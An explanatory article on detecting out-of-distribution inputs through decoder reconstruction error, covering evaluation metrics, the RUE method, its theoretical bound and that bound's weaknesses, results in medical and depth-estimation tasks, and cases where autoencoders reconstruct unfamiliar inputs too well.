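# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by reconstruction: encoder-decoder uncertainty scores in the input space, and how to run them on small devices

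## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why use a decoder for it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because a neural network computes an output for any input of the right shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads that is shown a Chinese sign. The sign detector will output one of its classes even though none of them is correct. An OOD detector runs beside the network and computes a score meant to be high on such inputs, so that the system can discard the prediction, call a person or fall back to a safe mode. One family of OOD detectors computes this score by trying to reconstruct the input from the network's internal activations,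 and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

In cars, robots, medical devices and sensor networks, a wrong output can injure someone or hide a fault, so Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as part of run-time safety monitoring. A remote server would respond too slowly for many of these systems, so the detector has to run on the device, using only the memory, time and power left over from the main network.

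### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers already output class probabilities, which look like a measure of doubt. Their last layer computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponential magnifies small differences, so with two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits already gives about 95% to the larger one. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for the input belonging to none of them.

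Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. Its average confidence was 91%. On images of printed letters it averaged 92%, higher than the 86% it averaged on digits it got wrong. Yet its confidence was usually even higher on digits it read correctly, so ranking inputs by their largest softmax probability separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones fairly well. The paper gave the field its name, and this ranking became the standard baseline.

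The largest softmax probability is still the baseline a decade later. Shin and Kim (2026) study the related problem of detecting a classifier's own mistakes, and in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* they explain the score's main weakness geometrically. The score is a single number computed from hundreds of activations. To a first approximation, small changes to the activations around a given input affect it only along one direction. In the image classifier ViT-B/16, that leaves 767 of 768 dimensions in which the activations can change without changing the confidence.

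### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines this more precisely, using distributions over pairs of an input and its correct label. A distribution is OOD if some regions hold nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier because the pair "car picture, car" never occurs in the animal data.

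By that reading, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, since "dog" is a known class. Researchers call a change in the classes a semantic shift and a change in how the inputs look a covariate shift, and they disagree on whether a detector should react to covariate shift. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts a kangaroo on a road, a car with an unusual bullbar, and a familiar scene in new weather as OOD. This broad reading is the natural one for a reconstruction score, because a decoder compares inputs and uses no labels.

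Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs barely resemble it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. The boundary between them is not sharp. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues could not divide the OOD test sets by content and instead sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. They put the nature photographs of iNaturalist in the far group, but the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists the same photographs as near.

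### Doubt from noise and doubt from missing data

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data, such as wrong labels or overlapping classes, which would remain even if we knew the true distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about that distribution, and it should shrink as we collect more data. In a scatter plot of red and blue points, aleatoric uncertainty is high where the colors mix, and epistemic uncertainty is high where there are no points.

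OOD detection is mostly about regions with no training data. Softmax output is a poor guide to them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites a 2020 warning by van Amersfoort and colleagues that the softmax distribution reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A reconstruction score tends to miss aleatoric uncertainty instead. An eye photograph on which two specialists would disagree may still be ordinary as a photograph, in which case a decoder will rebuild it well. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself rough, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account of it contains contradictions. The two terms are more useful for identifying what a score might miss than as quantities to measure exactly.

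### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate OOD from ID inputs without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, though many papers report it as a percentage.

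Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3, 5 and 6. That makes nine pairs:

| | ID input scoring 1 | ID input scoring 2 | ID input scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input scoring 3 | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD lower |
| OOD input scoring 5 | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD higher |
| OOD input scoring 6 | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD higher |

The OOD input wins eight of the nine, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a win.

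The false alarm rate at 95% detection, usually written FPR@95, is the share of ID inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With three OOD inputs, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold can be no higher than 3. The detector then also flags the ID input scoring 4, so the false alarm rate is one in three. Some papers reverse the definition. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass and reports the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Both versions give one third here, but they generally differ, so figures from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

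The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of OOD inputs caught. In the example, ranked from the highest score of 6 down, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three OOD inputs. The average of these, a common estimate of the area, is 0.92. If ID inputs are ten times as common, with ten at each of the scores 1, 2 and 4, the AUROC and the false alarm rate stay the same, but precision at the last OOD input drops to 3/13 and the average to 0.74. On a device that receives an unfamiliar input once a week, most alarms can therefore be false even when the AUROC is high.

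On these measures, the softmax baseline does reasonably well on some datasets and poorly on others. With ImageNet as the ID data, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 94.0% on iNaturalist, a far OOD set, and 76.9% on SSB-hard, a near one. Newer detectors have improved more on far OOD than on near. *TINS* (2026) reaches 99.9% and 81.4% on the same two sets. Part of the difference between near and far results is built in, because the ImageNet sets were classed as near or far by measured difficulty. On CIFAR-100, where the sets were grouped by image content, the baseline in *AOE* (2026) does slightly worse on far OOD (77.8%) than on near (80.3%).

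Medical images can be harder still. Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, trained a glaucoma classifier on one collection of eye photographs and tested it on two others with different acquisition methods. They scored each image by the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the output is spread over the classes. The AUROC was 0.38 on one test collection and 0.49 on the other. A value below 0.5 means that the classifier tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones.

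### Encoders, decoders and autoencoders

A network's internal activations hold more information than its final probabilities. The network being monitored, called the task network, has an encoder that turns the input x into internal activations called features, and a prediction head that turns the features into an answer. A decoder is another network, trained to rebuild x from the features. Some detectors score the features directly. With a decoder, a detector can instead compare the reconstruction with the input pixel by pixel, or reading by reading, because both have the same shape.

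An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together only to reproduce the input. Its narrowest layer usually has far fewer numbers than the input, because with a larger layer the network could simply copy the input. The space of possible values at that layer is called the latent space.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, maps each input to a small cloud in the latent space instead of a point. For each latent dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ; training draws a random point z from that bell curve and gives it to the decoder. The quantity to minimize has two terms:

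L(x) = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first, the reconstruction term, amounts to the squared error between the input and its reconstruction if the decoder's noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud q(z|x) lies from a fixed reference p(z), normally a standard normal distribution. With that reference, the divergence equals ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. The reconstruction term pushes the clouds apart so that the decoder can distinguish inputs, and the divergence term pulls them together, which keeps the latent space free of large gaps.

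Reconstruction error can reveal unfamiliar inputs because the narrow layer has room only for the regularities of the training data, and an input that breaks them loses whatever does not fit. For example, if the training data are pairs of nearly equal sensor readings between 0 and 5, an encoder that can keep only one number does best to keep their average, which the decoder then outputs twice. The pair (3.0, 3.2) comes back as (3.1, 3.1), with a total absolute error of 0.2, while the pair (3, −1) comes back as (1, 1), with an error of 4. But the pair (50, 50) comes back perfectly although nothing like it was in the training data, so a low error does not prove that an input is familiar.

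### From novelty detectors to attached decoders

Accounts of the idea often start with Sakurada and Yairi's *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014). They trained autoencoders on simulated data and spacecraft telemetry, and caught subtle anomalies missed by linear principal component analysis, a classical method that compresses data along its main directions of variation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) credit Sakurada and Yairi with pioneering work and still include an autoencoder among the eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error.

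The idea is about two decades older than that. In the mid-1990s Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained an autoencoder on examples of only one class and used it to recognize everything else as novel. At Siemens, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues did the same in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, because their classifiers didn't transfer between motors. The classifiers told healthy from faulty motors with up to 100% accuracy on the motor that supplied the training data, but with 55% at best on a second motor. Nobody could collect fault recordings from every motor in advance, so they trained an autoencoder on each motor's healthy current spectrum, with about 320 inputs and 20 hidden units, and used the squared reconstruction error as the alarm signal. At one of three trial sites, a clogged pump filter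 raised the daily average error from under one standard deviation above normal to more than twenty. This was the only failure that had occurred at the trial sites by then, so it shows that the method could work outside the laboratory but gives little evidence of how often it would.

These detectors were standalone, but Pomerleau had already attached a decoder to a task network in the early 1990s, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*. His network steered a test vehicle using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and he added output units that reconstructed the image from the hidden units used for steering. As the vehicle went from a one-lane road onto a two-lane street that the network had not seen in training, reconstruction error and steering error rose together, with a correlation of 0.92. The system used the reconstruction error to slow the vehicle and to choose between networks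 trained for different roads. The correlation comes from a single quarter-mile stretch, and Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small hidden layer and the narrow range of training situations. He also saw a risk in training the network on both tasks at once, because the hidden units then have to store detail that steering does not need.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested an attached decoder in the paper that set the softmax baseline. They trained a classifier and a decoder jointly, froze them, and added a small module that learned to distinguish clean from distorted inputs, partly from the squared difference between input and reconstruction. Average AUROC rose from 80% to 97% in speech recognition and from 93% to 100% on MNIST. These gains cannot be attributed to reconstruction alone, because the module was trained on distorted examples.

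More recent work removes the conflict that worried Pomerleau by training in two steps. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) describes the Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE), which trains the task network first, then trains a decoder to reconstruct inputs from that network's fixed features. This leaves the task network's predictions unchanged.

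## How does a reconstruction error become an uncertainty score?

To use reconstruction error as a measure of a prediction's uncertainty, we need a reason to expect the model to predict less reliably on inputs that are hard to reconstruct. That reason depends on which encoder supplies the features.

### Stand-alone autoencoders and attached decoders

A stand-alone autoencoder has its own encoder, so its score for an input is the same whichever task network runs beside it. An attached decoder reconstructs the input from the task network's features, so its score also depends on what that network retains. If a network that estimates distances discards most color information, for example, a decoder attached to it has to infer the colors from shapes, and will fill in the colors that were usual in the training data. An image with unusual colors then gets a high score, even though a stand-alone autoencoder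 could store and reproduce those colors.

Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, compared the two designs. Monocular depth estimation means estimating from a single photograph how far away each point is. They used two depth networks, the convolutional Monodepth2 and the transformer-based MonoViT, both trained on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded in Germany. The detectors had to tell KITTI images from indoor scenes, Indian roads and computer-generated streets. The average AUROC over the three OOD sets was:

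| Detector | Monodepth2 | MonoViT |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone autoencoder | 52.2% | 35.0% |
| Decoder trained together with the depth network | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Decoder added to the finished depth network | 96.0% | 97.7% |

The autoencoder reconstructed every image well, familiar or not. The attached decoder reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar scenes but got their colors wrong. Hornauer and colleagues conclude that features learned for depth limit the decoder to images like the training data, while features learned for reconstruction work on images in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders. The image decoder receives features from several encoder layers, including early ones that retain most of the image, so such an autoencoder can copy its input without compressing it. One with a single narrow layer might have been better at detecting unfamiliar images.

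Training the decoder together with the depth network raised the relative depth error from 0.090 to 0.101 for Monodepth2 and from 0.079 to 0.085 for MonoViT. Pomerleau had feared this kind of accuracy loss in his steering network. Khoshsirat (2020), in *Quantifying Uncertainty from Different Sources in Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, nevertheless argued for joint training, because learning the labels keeps the classes apart in the narrowest layer and should make inputs from unknown classes easier to spot. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Khoshsirat's system detected 95.0% of OOD images, against 91.5% for a plain autoencoder. But the system also included classifiers trained on examples of unknown data, so joint training may not explain the improvement.

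### Computing RUE

RUE avoids the conflict by leaving the task network alone. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Model for Health Signal Prediction*, start from a task network with an encoder f and a prediction head h, and add a decoder g:

1. Train f and h on the task, for example by minimizing the squared error ‖y − h(f(x))‖² between the correct answer y and the prediction.
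2. Freeze f.
3. Train g on the same ID inputs to minimize ‖x − g(f(x))‖². This step needs no labels.
4. For each new input x, compute the reconstruction x̂ = g(f(x)) and the score RUE(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₁ = Σ_j |x_j − x̂_j|.

The best possible decoder under the squared error in step 3 outputs the average of all training inputs that share the given features. With this decoder, RUE is the distance between an input and the average training input with the same features. RUE is usually above zero even for ID inputs, because inputs with the same features differ in the details that the encoder discards.

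If the decoder rebuilds the input x = (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) as (0.9, 0.5, 0.8), the absolute errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.6. RUE is their sum, 0.7, and six sevenths of it comes from the third variable. The individual errors show which parts of the input look unfamiliar. For an image, there is one error per pixel, so the errors can be laid over the picture as a map. For a hospital patient, they point to a particular reading, such as the heart rate three minutes ago.

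Adding up the errors in the map can hide a peak in one variable, as *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* warns. If each of 30 variables normally has an error of 0.05, the total is 1.5. When one of them jumps to 0.6, the total rises to 2.05, which small fluctuations in the other 29 might also produce. The total also depends on units. An error of 5 in blood pressure, measured in millimeters of mercury, would outweigh an error of 0.05 in oxygen saturation, written as a fraction, even though the oxygen error matters more to the patient. Wang and colleagues put all signals on a common scale by subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

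The map also doesn't necessarily show why a prediction is wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified immature white blood cell. The cell's unusual feature was the shape of its nucleus, but the RUE map highlighted every cell in the picture. Xu and colleagues found that in eye photographs, such maps highlight blood vessels, which are hard to reconstruct, more than the optic disc, where glaucoma shows. Two variants of RUE try to correct this. One, egRUE, weights each variable's error by that variable's influence on the prediction. The other, DRUE, compares two reconstructions.

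### Choosing the distance

RUE uses the L1 distance, the sum of absolute errors. Squared error gives more weight to large individual errors. In the three-variable example, the squared errors sum to 0.37, and the third variable contributes 97% of that. An input with three errors of 0.3 has a larger L1 distance than the example (0.9 against 0.7) but a smaller squared distance (0.27 against 0.37). Squared error is therefore better for detecting faults that strongly affect a few variables, and L1 is better for small deviations spread over many.

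Both distances treat each pixel separately. Structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of image quality, compares small patches instead. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the original patch, μ̂ and σ̂ for those of its reconstruction, and c for the covariance between the two, it is, apart from small stabilizing constants,

SSIM = [2μμ̂ / (μ² + μ̂²)] · [2c / (σ² + σ̂²)]

SSIM gives identical patches a score of 1. Suppose a patch has three pixels with values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). A uniformly brighter reconstruction, (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), and one that has lost contrast, (0.35, 0.4, 0.45), both have an L1 distance of 0.3 from the original, but the brighter one has an SSIM of 0.98 and the other 0.47. SSIM therefore suits cases where blur indicates an out-of-distribution input and lighting changes are irrelevant. It would be risky for the depth decoder of Hornauer and colleagues, which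 kept the outlines but got the colors wrong.

A VAE can also take into account how much each variable normally varies. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, score an input by how probable it is under the decoder's output. The detector draws several points z from the cloud that the encoder assigns to x. For each z, the decoder outputs a mean m_j and a standard deviation s_j for every input variable, and the detector averages the resulting probabilities of x. With Gaussian noise, the negative logarithm of the probability for one z is, up to a constant,

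Σ_j [(x_j − m_j)² / (2s_j²) + log s_j]

Suppose that in the three-variable example s is 0.02 for the first variable and 0.6 for the third. The first variable's error of 0.1 is then five standard deviations, while the third variable's error of 0.6 is only one. This makes the first variable more suspicious than the third, the reverse of their order under L1. An and Cho report that reconstruction probability outperformed plain reconstruction error from autoencoders and principal component analysis. Its weakness is that the network also has to learn the standard deviations, which may be wrong far from the training data. If s_j is too large on an unfamiliar input, a large error counts for less than it should.

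### From reconstruction error to prediction error

Whatever the distance, it measures only how well the input was rebuilt. Wang and colleagues made the step to prediction error in 2023 with two assumptions:

- The task network predicts well on inputs similar to its training data and poorly on unfamiliar ones.
- The decoder rebuilds inputs similar to the training data well and unfamiliar ones poorly.

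If both hold, the two errors rise together as inputs move away from the training data, although neither causes the other.

They illustrated this with 20,000 points from a noisy sine curve. They trained the network on points with x between 0 and 20 and tested it on points from −10 to 0 and from 20 to 30. RUE was low inside the training range and grew with distance outside it. The input was a single number, so no layer could be narrower than the input. The high scores must have come from how the network extrapolates, rather than from a layer too small to hold the input.

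Either assumption can fail. A network may correctly classify photographs from a new camera despite their unfamiliar colors, which makes the high score a false alarm. Noise can also make a prediction far off on a familiar input, even though the score is low. When Wang and colleagues increased the noise in the sine curve, RUE tracked prediction error less closely. They recommend pairing RUE with methods that measure noise and model uncertainty.

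### The error bound and its premises

In 2026 Wang and colleagues put forward a theorem that would make the link much tighter. It states that there are positive constants ℓ and r, which depend on the model but not on the input, such that for every input x

ℓ · RUE(x) ≤ ‖y − h(f(x))‖₁ ≤ r · RUE(x)

If this held for real networks with a known and reasonably small r, a low score would guarantee an accurate prediction.

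The proof assumes that every layer is linear, with k units and an invertible weight matrix W. If the activations of one layer are off by a vector Δ, those of the next are off by WΔ, whose L1 norm is at most k · max|W_ij| times that of Δ. Because W is invertible, the error in the next layer also bounds Δ in the same way, with W⁻¹ in place of W. The proof applies these bounds along two paths from the encoder's last layer, one to the prediction and one to the reconstruction. If the same error Δ in the features causes both output errors, then each is bounded above and below by multiples of ‖Δ‖₁, and therefore by multiples of the other.

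The weakest step is using the same Δ for both errors. The prediction error corresponds to the change in the features that would have produced the right answer, and the reconstruction error to the change that would have reproduced the input. These changes are generally different vectors, even if the prediction model is well trained, as Wang and colleagues assume. For example, two patients with identical records, one ill and one healthy, have the same features, prediction and RUE. If the prediction is exactly right for the healthy patient, the left inequality forces RUE to be zero. The right inequality then requires the prediction to be exactly right for the ill patient too, which is impossible.

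The assumption of invertible linear layers causes a different problem, because the features then contain the whole input. If the training data vary in every direction, the best linear decoder is the exact inverse of the encoder, so it rebuilds every input perfectly, including unfamiliar ones. RUE would then be zero everywhere, and the theorem would imply that the network never makes a mistake.

Real networks meet neither condition. Common activation functions such as the rectified linear unit set negative values to zero, which can erase differences between inputs. Many networks also have a bottleneck. ResNet-18, the image classifier used by Xu and colleagues, turns a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into 25,088 activations in its last convolutional block, and then averages these down to 512. Different images can share the same features, and no decoder can rebuild all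 of them from those features alone. Correct predictions will therefore often have a RUE above zero, whereas the left inequality requires it to be zero when the prediction is exactly right.

The right inequality matters more for safety. An input rebuilt perfectly has a RUE of zero, so by the theorem its prediction must be exactly right, and a single wrong prediction on such an input would refute the theorem. In practice, reconstructions are rarely perfect, and for any finite set of inputs with nonzero scores, the inequality holds when r is the largest ratio of prediction error to RUE in the set. But such an r can be too large to be useful. The constant in the proof contains a factor of k for every layer of the head and the decoder. With 128 units per layer, one layer in the head and two in the decoder, these factors multiply to 128³, or about 2.1 million, before multiplying by the largest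 weights.

The case for RUE therefore depends on how well it correlates with the classifier's loss in practice. Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.59 for predicting lung cancer from health records, 0.54 for colorectal cancer and 0.40 for retinal scans. With correlations of this size, RUE can help decide which predictions to check first, but a wrong prediction can still get a low uncertainty score.

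### Forecasting vital signs

A preprint of December 2023 on forecasting health signals first described RUE, although *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* credits two conference papers of 2024 with introducing it, one on automated trading and one on images of the inside of arteries. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues used intensive-care recordings from the MIMIC database for the 57 patients who had all six signals they needed: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and three measures of blood pressure. Their network used the past five minutes of these signals to forecast each signal one, two and three minutes ahead. They split the data by patient, so the test patients were new to the network.

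The original study compared RUE with two standard methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that outputs a spread with every prediction. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so the study limited the training data to ten patients for this comparison. The 2025 follow-up repeated the MIMIC experiment with more methods and added hourly data from the PhysioNet Challenge 2012, a collection with 2,485 intensive-care patients. The strongest competing methods by correlation were a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and deep evidential regression, which trains the network to output the parameters of a distribution.

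The table gives the correlation of each uncertainty score with the absolute forecast error. A step is one minute for MIMIC and one hour for PhysioNet.

| Data | Method | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, ten training patients (2023) | RUE | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| | Gaussian process | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MIMIC (2025) | RUE | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
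| | Bayesian neural network | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| PhysioNet (2025) | RUE | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | Deep evidential regression | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

RUE had the highest correlation in every column, but even with a correlation of 0.49, a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the error. The preprint attributes the rest to sources of error that RUE does not measure. The MIMIC test set is also small, at about a fifth of 57 patients.

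RUE's lead also depends on the measure. The follow-up discarded the most uncertain forecasts, calculated the average error of the rest, and averaged the results over different shares discarded. On this measure, a faster version of the Gaussian process did about as well as RUE, and slightly better on PhysioNet. This may be partly because its forecasts were the most accurate on both datasets.

### Estimating depth and radiation dose

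In their depth experiments, Hornauer and colleagues used the same two-step training with images. They copied the architecture of the depth decoder, changed its output from one depth value per pixel to three color values, and trained the copy from scratch with the depth encoder frozen. Copying the decoder lets the method work with both convolutional networks and transformers. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute error among the three color channels, then averaged these errors over all pixels to get the score.

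With KITTI as the in-distribution data, AUROC was above 97% on computer-generated streets and above 99% on indoor scenes. Indian roads were the hardest, at 89.3% for Monodepth2 and 96.0% for MonoViT. With the threshold set so that 95% of KITTI images passed, 25% of the Indian images also passed for Monodepth2 and 15% for MonoViT. The best competing method on Indian roads had an AUROC of 59.6% for Monodepth2, where it compared the depth estimates for an image and its mirror image, and 64.2% for MonoViT, where it was Monte Carlo dropout.

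The results were weaker when the ID data was NYU Depth V2, a large and varied set of indoor scenes, and the OOD data was outdoor photographs. With Monodepth2, the AUROC was 74.8%, below the 77.3% of a version trained to predict its own error. With Pixelformer, a larger transformer, the AUROC rose to 93.2%. Hornauer and colleagues suggest that the larger network learns richer features. How well the same decoder design works therefore depends on the task network it is attached to.

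These figures measure how well the score detects images from another dataset, not how well it detects wrong depth estimates. The computer-generated streets had both higher scores and worse depth estimates than KITTI, with more than three times the relative depth error. This supports the assumption that the task network does worse on unfamiliar datasets as a whole, but it does not show that the individual images with the highest scores had the worst depth estimates.

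*Can input reconstruction be used to directly estimate uncertainty* (Huet-Dastarac, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests the link between reconstruction error and prediction error patient by patient. The network predicts the proton dose distribution for patients with head and neck cancer from a computed tomography (CT) scan and outlines of the tumor and nearby organs. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues added a second decoder that rebuilds the scan, and used the mean squared error of the rebuilt scan inside the body as the uncertainty score. They trained the encoder and both decoders together, which RUE does not do, but found no significant loss of accuracy in the predicted dose.

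In 55 test patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, the score's correlation with the dose error was 0.620. The correlation was 0.613 for the best version of Monte Carlo dropout and 0.447 for an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. With so few patients, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.08, so the small lead over dropout could easily be due to chance. The reconstruction score is more practical, however, because it needs only one network run, while the other methods needed 20.

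The difference was much clearer for OOD detection. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues used ten patients with tumors elsewhere in the head and neck, a shift that a clinician could easily overlook in an automated workflow. All ten scored higher than every ID patient. The gap between the groups was 34 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the ensemble and at most 1.2 for dropout. For one of the ten, the network predicted spots of 130 gray (the unit of absorbed dose), although the highest prescribed dose was 70. Ten patients from one hospital are too few to estimate how often the method would miss such cases. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues point out that both of their decoders minimize the same kind of error, which may make the correlation between dose error and reconstruction error easier to obtain. They propose testing the method on a task with a different loss, such as outlining organs.

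## When does a decoder rebuild unfamiliar inputs too well?

RUE relies on the decoder's error being high on unfamiliar inputs, but training only lowers the error on ID inputs and doesn't constrain it elsewhere. If the decoder generalizes well enough to rebuild an OOD input accurately, the score is low and the detector misses the input.

### Zero error far from the data

The earlier example of two nearly equal sensor readings shows the problem in its simplest form. The autoencoder replaces both readings with their average, which projects every point onto the line x = y. The error therefore depends only on a point's distance from that line. The point (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), with a squared error of (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The point (100, 100) is already on the line, so its error is zero, and it would stay zero however far the point moved along the line.

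Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for any number of dimensions, building on a result from 1988. Principal component analysis keeps d orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix V, and reconstructs a row vector x as xVVᵀ. Take any point a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, the reconstruction of a is cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a, so the error is zero. Since c can have any length, a can be as far from the data as we like. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum keeps the same d directions, so the proof covers it too.

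Reconstruction error can also be low in the gap between separate groups of familiar inputs. If two sensors are never active together, every training point has the form (a, 0) or (0, b). A linear network that reproduces both kinds exactly must also reproduce (a, b), because its reconstruction of a sum is the sum of the reconstructions. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this join blindness. A nonlinear network could reconstruct only the two lines well, but the ordinary reconstruction loss doesn't penalize it for also reconstructing the rest of the plane they span.

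### Nonlinear networks

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is made of linear pieces because each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on. Bouman and Heskes argue that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network acts as a single linear map there and the linear argument can apply again.

The better the decoder still undoes the encoder in that region, the lower the error stays. With one input variable, the reconstruction beyond the edge has the form ax + b, so the error |(1 − a)x − b| grows with distance unless a is exactly 1. RUE grew with distance in the sine-curve experiment. But with many input variables, the decoder has to undo the encoder along only one direction to create a long strip of low error.

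Bouman and Heskes looked for such strips by training small autoencoders, with one unit in the narrowest layer, on two-dimensional data and mapping the error over the plane. With ReLUs and a single cluster of points, they found an area well outside the data where reconstruction was near-perfect and errors were lower than in much of the area the data occupied. With two clusters, another such area appeared between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way, but they left a band of low error between two clusters. Deep networks of sigmoid units are also hard to train because their gradients shrink from layer to layer.

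The same thing happened with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a latent space of only two dimensions. They decoded points from across the latent space and measured the network's error in rebuilding the resulting images. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. For a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

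The decoder generated these images, so they would be reconstructed perfectly if the encoder mapped each one back to the point it came from. A camera might never produce similar images. The problem also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some runs the low-error areas disappeared in one pass through the training data and came back in the next. One area at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which a good detector should accept. The experiment proves that a detector can badly miss some unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't measure how often such inputs occur. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for them before relying on a detector. An input designed to deceive the detector can also have a low reconstruction error.

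### Simple images are easy to rebuild

Ordinary OOD images can escape detection because they are simple. For example, suppose a decoder can reproduce only the average brightness of each four-pixel patch. It reconstructs a busy patch from a familiar photograph, (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7), as 0.5 everywhere, with a total absolute error of 1.0. But it reconstructs a patch of blank wall, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), with no error, even if the training data contained no walls.

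Yamaç and colleagues observed this effect in a VAE trained on sharp, high-quality photographs. They measured its reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels more means a tenth of the mean squared error. The VAE scored 27.6 decibels on clean photographs and 37.0 on heavily blurred ones, so blurring made the error almost nine times smaller. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests. A plain autoencoder in the same study failed because it copied everything, scoring 63.0 decibels on the clean photographs and 62.7 on the blurred ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.504 over all 16 tests, which also included noise, rain and underwater images.

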